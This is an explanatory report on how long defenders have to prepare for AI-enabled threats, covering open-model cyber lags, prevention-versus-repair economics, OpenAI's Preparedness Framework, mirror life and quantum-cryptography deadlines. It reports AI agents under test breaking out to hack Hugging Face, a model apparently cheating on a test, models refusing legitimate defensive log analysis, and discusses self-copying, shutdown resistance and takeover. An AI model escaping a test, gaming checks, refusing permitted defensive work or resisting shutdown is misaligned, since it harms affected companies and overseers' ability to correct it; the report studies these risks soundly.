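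AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later in July, UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models, so it looked at first as if open models would need some time to make the same jump. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded that it could build complete exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in) by itself, as Mythos Preview could. On one test of attacks on Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded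 in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

The second part of the window had lasted about four months for that ability. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, because it sells closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that others would soon catch up. GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests by other groups. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and it followed a progression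 that the company had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

These results are compatible because a model can catch up on one skill while still lagging on average across skills. A browser company has to plan for the skill that models acquire first.

The table adds the oldest estimate, a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite.

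| Source | Abilities | Period or models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, citing Epoch AI | Varied by task | Up to 2024 | 5–22 |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| AISI | Cyber | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

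### Different attackers, different windows

All these figures measure the time between two releases, whereas the window closes when a particular attacker can act. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a well-equipped attacker need not wait for an open release. It can steal the weights, buy access to the hosted model through an intermediary, use a comparable foreign model, or "distil" the original by training its own model on the original's answers.

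An attacker with several possible routes to a model's capabilities can expect to get them sooner than by any one route alone. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance per year of succeeding, independently of the others, so the rates can be added. Suppose an attacker would wait on average two years to steal a model, three to distil it and six for a rival to release something similar. The rates are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 per year, which sum to 1, so the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. Real routes are not independent (one corrupt employee could both steal weights and sell access), and Commey's own values are illustrative. He says nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers actually need.

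Distillation may also be slower for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A developer distilling a hosted model can learn only from the answers it gives, and those will include few exploits if the provider blocks requests for them.

The length of the window also depends on when rival developers choose to release their models, though recent delays have been short. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, for 264 days.

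Hardware requirements can also keep the window open after a model's weights are public. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, and few small criminal groups have that many. But these requirements vary a lot between models. Commey notes that the larger of OpenAI's two open models from 2025 runs on a single processor, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

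### Hacking and biology

A cyberattacker needs little besides the model. Building an exploit used to require scarce expertise in taking software apart, but Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed this obstacle. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit for Chrome. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40.

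A defender who has repaired a flaw may still be exposed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver repairs, not just write them, before the preparation window closes.

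In the month GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions, a security consultant told Axios in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Discussing a model on a forum is far from successfully attacking a power company, but it suggests that for ordinary cybercrime the window closes only weeks after the weights are released.

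In biology, someone who downloads a model still has most of the work to do. Active Site's novices mostly failed at that work, with or without AI, even though they had all the materials. A real attacker would first have to obtain materials and equipment. For a novice, then, the window could stay open long after the model is public, although nobody has measured how long. For a trained virologist with a laboratory, who faces far fewer obstacles, it could close on the day of release.

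Toner thought the forecast was already clear enough in 2025 to start work on defences against novices who use AI to create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Active Site's results suggest that the models of mid-2025 did not yet give that help, at least for laboratory work. If so, the first part of the window would be longer than OpenAI's statement implied, and anyone who started then would have more time. Governments can also still control some of the physical steps, such as orders for synthetic DNA, after a model's weights become publicly available.

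### When the AI system is the threat

The second part of the window exists because a human attacker must first obtain a capable model. If the AI system itself does the damage, harm becomes possible as soon as the first developer runs the model, perhaps only as a test, so there is no second part and the whole defence has to be built during the first. Toner says that her argument for adaptation buffers does not cover AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

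The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* describes it as the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company's defences during their developer's own evaluation. When OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it named the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation in August identified an unreleased internal research model as the main driver of the break-in.

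Hugging Face was therefore attacked mainly by a model that even OpenAI's customers could not use. The months-long lag between closed and open models did not protect the company, and a government test just before release would not have either. The company recovered and could learn from the attack, so the harm was not severe in the sense used here. But a more dangerous model that escaped from a test in the same way would leave outsiders just as little time to prepare.

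The recovery also complicates the case for keeping models closed, because an open model can help people recover from one threat even if it ends the preparation window for another. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models through commercial services. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, so we can't tell from this case how often such refusals delay a defence.

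### If AI research speeds up

Clymer and colleagues consider what would happen if AI agents took over most of the work of improving AI. They are concerned about a point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and with help from only a handful of people. They call this speculative and are highly uncertain whether it will happen. If it did, safety measures and government action could fall behind what the models can do, a problem they call adaptation lag.

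The first part of the window would almost certainly shrink. If forecasters can see two generations of models ahead and each generation takes a year, they can give two years' notice. If research runs four times as fast, they can give only six months' notice, but the grid operator still needs 18 months. Forecasters would also have to predict the acceleration, and their record on timing is poor.

The effect on the second part is harder to predict. Automated research would find cheaper ways to reach a given ability, so smaller developers could reach it sooner. But if a leading company kept its research agents and discoveries to itself, open developers could lag further behind.

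Theft would become more serious in either case. At present, a thief gets a model with the abilities it had when it was stolen. Clymer and colleagues worry about models that keep improving after they leak and become dangerous only months or years later. One theft could then end the time available to prepare for capabilities that no model had yet shown. The researchers recommend security good enough to stop even very well-resourced attackers, and expect this to take AI companies years of work.

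They also state that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, but give no breakdown. Every lag measured in 2026 was well under one year.

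## When prevention costs less than repair

A defender with only months to prepare can't guard against every threat and has to choose which ones are worth preventing. That choice depends on how likely each threat is, as well as on whether prevention costs less than repair, because a threat that is never realised leaves nothing to repair.

Let *C* be the cost of prevention, *p* the probability that the harm will happen without it, and *e* the share of that risk that prevention removes. Let *R* be the cost of repair and *H* the harm that no repair can undo, in the same units. Without prevention the expected loss is *p*(*R* + *H*), and with it the total is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)(*R* + *H*). Prevention is worth buying when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

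*C* < *p* × *e* × (*R* + *H*)

Suppose a utility faces a 5 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $50 million to repair, and a defence would remove 80 per cent of that risk. If repair would undo all the harm, the defence is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 50, or $2 million. A $10 million defence would be far cheaper than the repair but still a bad purchase, because there is a 95 per cent chance that no repair would be needed. Now suppose the attack would also do $1,000 million of irreparable harm. The defence is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,050, or $42 million.

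Of that $42 million, $40 million comes from the irreparable harm. For unlikely threats, then, prevention has no general advantage over repair, and whether it is the better choice depends mostly on how much of the harm can't be repaired.

The condition simplifies the decision by treating a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, and by leaving out the value of waiting for better evidence. It is also only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity specialists thought that AI as good as a top team of virologists would multiply the risk of a major epidemic by five. A health agency that believed them could justify spending five times as much on the same defence once AI reached that level.

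### Floods, storms and earthquakes

The best-known evidence that prevention saves money comes from disaster engineering. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) compares the extra cost of stronger buildings and infrastructure in the United States with the losses that the added strength should prevent over their lifetimes. These losses include property damage, interrupted business, the cost of temporary housing and, for some measures, deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress.

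| Measure | Cost ($ billion) | Savings ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building to 2018 codes instead of those of about 1990 (one year's construction) | 1.2 | 13 | 11:1 |
| Building above code where it pays (one year's construction) | 4 | 16 | 4:1 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | 520 | 2,200 | 4:1 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4:1 |
| Federal grants over 23 years | 27 | 160 | 6:1 |

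Some of the sponsors had a stake in the findings. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) lists the federal housing department as the funder of that year's report, and the International Code Council and an insurers' safety institute among the funders of earlier editions. The council publishes the codes that perform so well in the first row, and the insurers' institute runs the hurricane standard that the researchers used to assess building above code. Their involvement is a reason to examine the method closely, though the researchers also published cases in which prevention lost money.

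Two choices in the method raise the ratios. According to EESI, an American environmental policy institute, the 2018 interim report assumed that a building lasts 75 years instead of 50, so it would go through more disasters. For federal grants, the report also discounted future savings at the government's cost of borrowing instead of the 7 per cent a year that federal budget rules call for. Avoiding $100 of damage 50 years from now is worth $37 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only $3 at 7 per cent.

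The averages for building above code also leave out most of the places where it would not pay. The earthquake average covers about 400 counties and excludes roughly 2,700 where the current code was already the best value. The wildfire average covers 21 per cent of the census blocks studied. So a ratio of 4:1 applies to well-chosen prevention, and an official who imposed the same standards everywhere would get much less for the money.

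The same measure can save more than it costs in one city but not in another, because the probability of the disaster differs. Replacing key water pipes to withstand earthquakes would save $8 for each dollar spent in San Francisco, $6 in Los Angeles and $2 in Seattle, but only 60 cents in Portland. Rebuilding a bridge in New Mexico saved 20 cents in flood damage for each dollar spent. The study also reports that the brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a Californian plant just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion. Such stories are persuasive partly because they are told after the earthquake has happened, which amounts to setting its probability, *p*, at 1.

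Preventing irreparable harm can account for most of the savings. Federal grants for protection against wind cost $13.6 billion and should save $70 billion, but $62 billion of that is the value the researchers put on preventing deaths, injuries and trauma. Without it, the grants would return 59 cents on the dollar. Property savings alone don't cover the cost of the earthquake grants either.

Flood grants, by contrast, should save more than they cost even if floods never hurt anyone. They cost $11.5 billion and should save $82 billion, of which only $5 billion comes from avoided casualties. They are justified by how likely the damage is, whereas other defences are justified because the harm can't be repaired. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a better than even chance of flooding at least once in 75 years. When harm is that likely, the savings on repairs alone can exceed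 the cost of prevention. This may be true of defences against recurring cybercrime, but defenders against a first attack of an unfamiliar kind usually can't claim such a high probability.

### Paying for everyone

In medicine, the general claim that prevention saves money is false. During the 2008 American presidential campaign, several candidates promised that preventive care would reduce health spending. Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein (2008) checked this against the research on costs in *Does Preventive Care Save Money?*. They concluded that some preventive measures did save money, but "the vast majority reviewed in the health economics literature do not" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

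KFF Health News' *Prevention Efforts Can Increase Overall Health Care Costs, Washington Post Reports* gives what may be the most important reason prevention can cost more than treatment, which is that preventive measures go to many more people than would have needed treatment. Suppose a drug costs $100 per person and halves the risk of an illness that would affect 1 per cent of people and cost $10,000 per case to treat. Giving it to 1,000 people costs $100,000. It prevents five of the ten expected cases and saves $50,000 in treatment, so the health service ends up $50,000 worse off, even though the drug costs a hundredth as much per person as treatment.

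The drug is still worth buying if each case also causes suffering or lost years of life that treatment can't restore, and society values avoiding that harm at more than $10,000. Asking only whether prevention saves money sets *H* at zero, and few people would run a health service that way. Doctors can also get more from the drug by giving it to people at higher risk. Among people with a 5 per cent risk, it saves $250 in treatment for each $100 spent.

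AI safeguards are similar, since a developer that checks every request pays to check many harmless ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's staff found after the break-in. Checking only high-risk requests would be cheaper, like giving the drug only to high-risk patients. But targeting will probably work less well than it does in medicine, because attackers try to look like ordinary users, while patients have no reason to hide their risk factors.

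### Mending software later

In software, correcting an error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design, according to a 2002 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology cited in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024). This is because a change that takes one sentence in a plan can require changing hundreds of lines of finished code, along with their tests and manuals.

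Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined the evidence that software faults cost more to fix the later they are found, and found that little of it was recent. Nearly every citation traced back to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm or his related work. One published table listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book drew on real projects, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM had reported that faults in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, but nobody outside the companies could check their data.

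The researchers then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their working time to the minute. Faults that dated from before development began took a median of 10 minutes to resolve at the design inspection and 11 minutes in system testing. Faults in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 33 during integration testing, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Only planning faults showed a significant increase, taking three times as long to resolve by unit testing. Boehm's chart for large projects had shown a hundredfold rise before delivery.

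These results don't refute the 30-fold figure, because that figure concerns released products and the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also found steep increases during development, so the lack of such increases in the new data should at least make people doubt the rest of what those studies reported. All 171 projects also used the same management method, which was designed to catch faults early, and the typical team had six people working for two months. The researchers acknowledge that delay may still be expensive in very large systems or those whose basic architecture is hard to change.

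Part of their explanation for the result is that updating software has become easy. A company that releases a new version every day can correct a mistake the next day. An AI developer whose model runs on its own servers is in roughly the same position, which favours an observe-and-mitigate approach to ordinary faults. A power company that can't interrupt its service to install an update is closer to the situation in Boehm's data.

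A fault can also do damage beyond the working time needed to fix it. Menzies and colleagues did not account for the severity of faults, and they cite the Mars Climate Orbiter as a reminder that small errors can do enormous damage. The spacecraft was lost because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The code would have been trivial to correct at any stage, but correcting it after the loss would not have recovered the spacecraft.

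Bliss and colleagues' case for early work is more convincing when they discuss the kind of protection design can give than when they discuss the cost of fixes. A patch closes a hole that somebody has already found, whereas a company that collects personal data only from users who opt in will lose less in a breach however the thief gets in. But designers can't allow for everything. The makers of MS-DOS built it for isolated machines with one user each, and it became unsuitable once people connected their computers to networks.

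### What repair cannot undo

If the argument for prevention depends so much on irreparable harm, defenders need to know what makes harm irreparable. Death is the simplest case. Money can support the survivors and rebuild the town, but it can't bring back the dead, so avoided casualties account for most of the savings from wind protection.

Harm that spreads by itself can be repairable at first and later become irreparable. Suppose every infected computer infects one more each day. The number doubles daily, so a team that needs ten days to respond faces about a thousand times as many infected machines as on the first day. In the cost condition, *R* then depends on how fast the defender can act. Once the harm spreads too fast for any available response to contain, the remaining damage belongs in *H*. Viruses and computer worms behave this way, and AI agents able to copy themselves to new machines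 might too.

Publishing a model's weights does no damage by itself, but afterwards the developer can no longer block a dangerous use for everyone at once. The remaining options are to protect the targets or pursue the culprits. How much this matters depends on the threat. If a published model finds browser flaws, browser companies can still patch them. A published model that helped people make a new pathogen would be much worse, because protecting billions of people would take vaccines that may not exist yet.

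Loss of control over an AI system would remove the means of repair more thoroughly. The usual remedies are to retrain the system or turn it off, and the system could prevent people from doing either.

Even against a severe threat, though, a safeguard is worth buying only if it works. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", often little more than descriptions of open research problems. The harm, *H*, may be immense, but the effectiveness of the safeguards, *e*, is unknown and possibly close to zero. This supports paying for research that could raise *e* more strongly than it supports installing the safeguards that exist today.

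The companies have also said little about the other quantities. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, which the researchers wanted expressed as a probability and a severity. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing and could miss good internal practice. But without figures for acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether a company is spending too much on a safeguard or far too little.

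### OpenAI's test

OpenAI uses a test of irreparability to decide which dangers deserve preparation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring certain capabilities in its new models and to having safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
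2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

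OpenAI's fifth criterion covers more than irreparable harm. A sudden blackout meets it even if engineers can restore the power within a week, because nobody has a chance to intervene partway through. It excludes harm that builds up gradually and that people could still remedy, which is where observing and mitigating works best. The five criteria don't include the cost of prevention or a minimum probability, so OpenAI can use them to decide what to prepare for but not how much to spend.

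Three groups of capabilities qualified for OpenAI's strictest preparation: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI added the last partly because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research could be impossible to remedy. A model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown did not qualify, although few harms seem more difficult to reverse. OpenAI judged its account of that threat too immature and made it a subject for research instead. An irreparable danger can therefore be left out of the strictest preparation because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

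Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also dropped mass manipulation from the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the fifth criterion, which leaves out harms that society can deal with after they start. He accepts that logic but argues that persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo once under way. This is a good objection, at least for extreme cases, because repair depends on people recognising that something has gone wrong, and successful manipulation could prevent that. The criterion seems reasonable for everyday propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can answer.

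Irreparability also affects how strict the safeguards are. OpenAI requires them before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level. For biology, the framework describes the Critical danger as a new agent that could kill millions and against which society has few safeguards. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate protections. Because a halt means giving up everything else the model could have done, only an enormous *H* could justify it.

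The April 2025 version was still in use in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after the Hugging Face break-in, so the criteria may change. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

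### Mirror life

Biologists have proposed preventing one threat entirely by never creating the organism that would pose it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left glove mirrors a right one, and all known life uses the same set of forms. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had earlier hoped to make mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

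Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They also feared that natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check. They judged repair inadequate because, even if medicines protected some patients, nobody could treat the wild plants and animals in whole ecosystems or retrieve the bacteria once they had spread. They thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, which would leave much more time to prepare than for any AI threat whose lag has been measured.

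Forgoing living mirror cells would sacrifice fairly little, which helps explain why so many scientists could agree on limits. Individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, so the scientists did not propose limiting that work. Prevention could also be very effective while no laboratory is close to making such a cell. AI developers face a harder choice, since a model that helps attackers find security flaws also helps defenders find them, and several companies can already build one.

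Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who works on mirror-image molecules, objected to the warning in *Nature* in 2025, arguing that a mirror organism remained a distant prospect and that fear of it should not hold back valuable molecular research. The danger is also uncertain, because nobody has observed how a mirror bacterium would fare outside a laboratory, and the obvious way to find out would be to create one, which the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent.

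Researchers discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and disagreed largely about how far short of a living cell the work should stop. Stopping earlier would give up more useful chemistry, which raises *C*, but stopping later would leave anyone who ignored the limit with fewer steps left to complete, which lowers *e*.

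## How early a defence must be started

The latest a defender can start is the date the threat arrives minus the defence's lead time. In the invented grid case, the operator's lead time is 18 months, so if the developer's restrictions hold until month 21, the operator can start as late as month 3. If a thief steals the model in month 12, the operator would have had to start six months before anyone could foresee the threat.

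The arrival date is a forecast, and any error in it shifts the start date by the same amount. Suppose a health agency needed three years to prepare for AI as good as top virologists. If it trusted the specialists who expected such AI after 2030, it could have waited until about the end of 2027 to start. To be ready for o3 in April 2025, it needed to start by April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

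Quantum code-breaking is a clearer case because scientists have known for three decades what the threat is and which systems it would hit, but they still don't know when it will arrive.

### Mosca's inequality

Much of the security of online communication depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. To break RSA-2048, a widely used scheme, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers whose product is a known 617-digit number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could do this efficiently. The method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, which is also widely used. Nobody is known to have such a computer, but engineers have been able to prepare for one since 1994, because Shor's result showed which schemes would fail and why.

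A company can remove malware or a corrupt insider once it discovers them, but cryptography is a foundation that takes many years to replace, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web traffic, software updates, electronic passports and remote access to cloud computers among the things that elliptic-curve schemes protect.

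Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace these schemes before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still where information has to stay secret for a long time. The security company Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives his rule as an inequality:

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Here *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *Z* is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If the inequality holds, it is already too late to protect some of the data.

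Suppose an organisation starts migrating to quantum-resistant encryption today and finishes in *Y* years. It sends its last message under the old encryption just before it finishes, and that message must stay secret for another *X* years. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives within *X* + *Y* years, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters.

If a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years (*X*), its migration to quantum-resistant encryption takes 5 years (*Y*), and a quantum computer that can break its old encryption arrives in 12 years (*Z*), the hospital exposes three years of traffic (*X* + *Y* − *Z*). These are the last three years of the migration, because messages sent in the first two no longer need protection when the computer arrives.

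Because attackers can store messages now and read them once the machine arrives, the hospital's latest start date was *Z* − *X* − *Y*, three years ago. If attackers could read messages only as they passed, the hospital would only need to finish before the machine arrived, so it could start as late as *Z* − *Y*, seven years from now. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites the American standards agency NIST for the name of this tactic, "harvest now, decrypt later". The hospital usually cannot know whether anyone is storing its messages.

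For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, *X* is roughly zero, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery and gains little by stockpiling old signatures. But some devices check software updates against a built-in key that may be impossible to change. For those, the lead time includes the years the old devices take to wear out.

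### The official deadlines

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets deadlines for the most important federal systems, apart from national security systems. The systems covered must use post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense for key establishment to come first because this step, in which two computers agree on a secret key, is the one that harvesting threatens.

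The US government's remaining systems have until 2035 to migrate to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. The European Union's roadmap sets a 2030 deadline for critical infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

The table gives the date by which an organisation must complete its migration to keep every message secret for as long as necessary. The two arrival dates are assumptions. The earlier one is the year IBM aims to have a machine with 100,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*.

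| Years the data must stay secret | If the machine arrives at the end of 2033 | If it arrives at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (signatures) | End of 2033 | End of 2040 |
| 5 | End of 2028 | End of 2035 |
| 10 | End of 2023 | End of 2030 |
| 25 | End of 2008 | End of 2015 |

Some secrets must be kept for ten years. An agency that meets the 2030 deadline fully protects these only if no capable machine arrives before the end of 2040. If one arrives at the end of 2033, the agency will have exposed seven years of these secrets, from 2024 to 2030. With the same arrival date, a system that migrates in 2035 will have exposed twelve years of them, from 2024 to 2035.

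Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, citing harvesting. She is right about long-lived secrets, but the same would be true of any deadline the government could have set in 2026, since no migration can protect a message that somebody has already recorded. Migration is still worthwhile, because each year sooner that an agency finishes protects another year of traffic. The inequality gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't show how much damage an earlier finish would prevent.

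The government could hardly have set the 2030 date much earlier. FedScoop reports that when a May 2022 memo set a goal of 2035, agencies had no finished standards to migrate to. NIST published the first standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST issued guidance to help agencies put their most sensitive systems first.

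### A shrinking machine

The date when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 encryption depends on how large a machine the attack needs, as well as how large a machine engineers can build. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that the attack would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, though with a longer running time of just under a week. Both estimates use the same hardware assumptions, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and better error correction.

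Three estimates from 2026 are lower still. Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within minutes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives its main result in its title and cites a design by Webster and colleagues that would break RSA-2048 in a month with 98,000 qubits. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) put the requirement at 22,593 cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

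| Estimate | Target | Qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | 1 month |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |

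Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without a "bit-flip", the kind of error the design suppresses. The best average so far is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would instead need about 45,000 qubits if engineers could extend the time between bit-flips to about an hour. Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, and their study has not yet been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

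Nobody has a working machine of any of these sizes, but a planner who looks only at hardware will overestimate *Z*. Suppose an attack needs a million qubits, the best machine has a thousand, and the number engineers can build doubles every year. At that rate, the gap would close in ten years. But the requirement also fell by a factor of 20 between 2019 and 2025, or a factor of about 1.65 a year. If it kept falling at that rate, the gap would close in less than six years. The requirement may not keep falling that fast, and the number of qubits is only one obstacle. The machine in Gidney's estimate would also have to run for days with very few errors.

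This progress may also become harder for outsiders to follow. Babbush and colleagues think researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks, and they withheld their own. Instead, they published a mathematical proof that lets anyone verify that they have a design of the stated size, without revealing the design. A hostile government would have no reason to publish even such a proof.

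### The probability of being late

Given this much uncertainty, subtracting the lead time from a single arrival date is a poor way to plan. According to Utimaco, Mosca estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a 1 in 7 chance of breaking some fundamental public-key scheme by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. If 2026 ends without such a break, these odds imply a chance of (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or 42 per cent, over the next five years. That is about 10 per cent a year, with a median wait of a little over six years. The odds are old and one person's judgement, but they are a reasonable starting point.

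Suppose, then, that a threat has the same chance of arriving in every year and that the median wait is 6 years. The chance that it has not arrived halves every 6 years, so the chance that it arrives within *t* years is:

1 − 2^(−*t*/6)

If a threat that has not yet arrived always has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the next 6 years, a defence that takes 3 years to build and is started today has a 1 − 2^(−3/6) = 1 − 0.707, or 29 per cent, chance of being late. If the defender starts 2 years later, the defence is ready 5 years from now, and the chance that it is late rises to 1 − 2^(−5/6) = 1 − 0.561, or 44 per cent.

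| Start | Defence ready | Probability of being late | Average time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 3 | 29% | 6 months |
| In 2 years | Year 5 | 44% | 14 months |
| In 3 years | Year 6 | 50% | 20 months |

The last column shows the time from when the threat arrives until the defence is complete, counted as zero when the defence is ready first. A two-year delay raises the probability of being late by about half but more than doubles the time unprotected, because a late defence is then usually late by a longer time.

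The bottom row shows the median arrival date minus the lead time. A defender who waits until then to start will be late half the time. One who accepts only a 5 per cent chance of being late needs the defence ready within about five months, and so should have started more than two and a half years ago.

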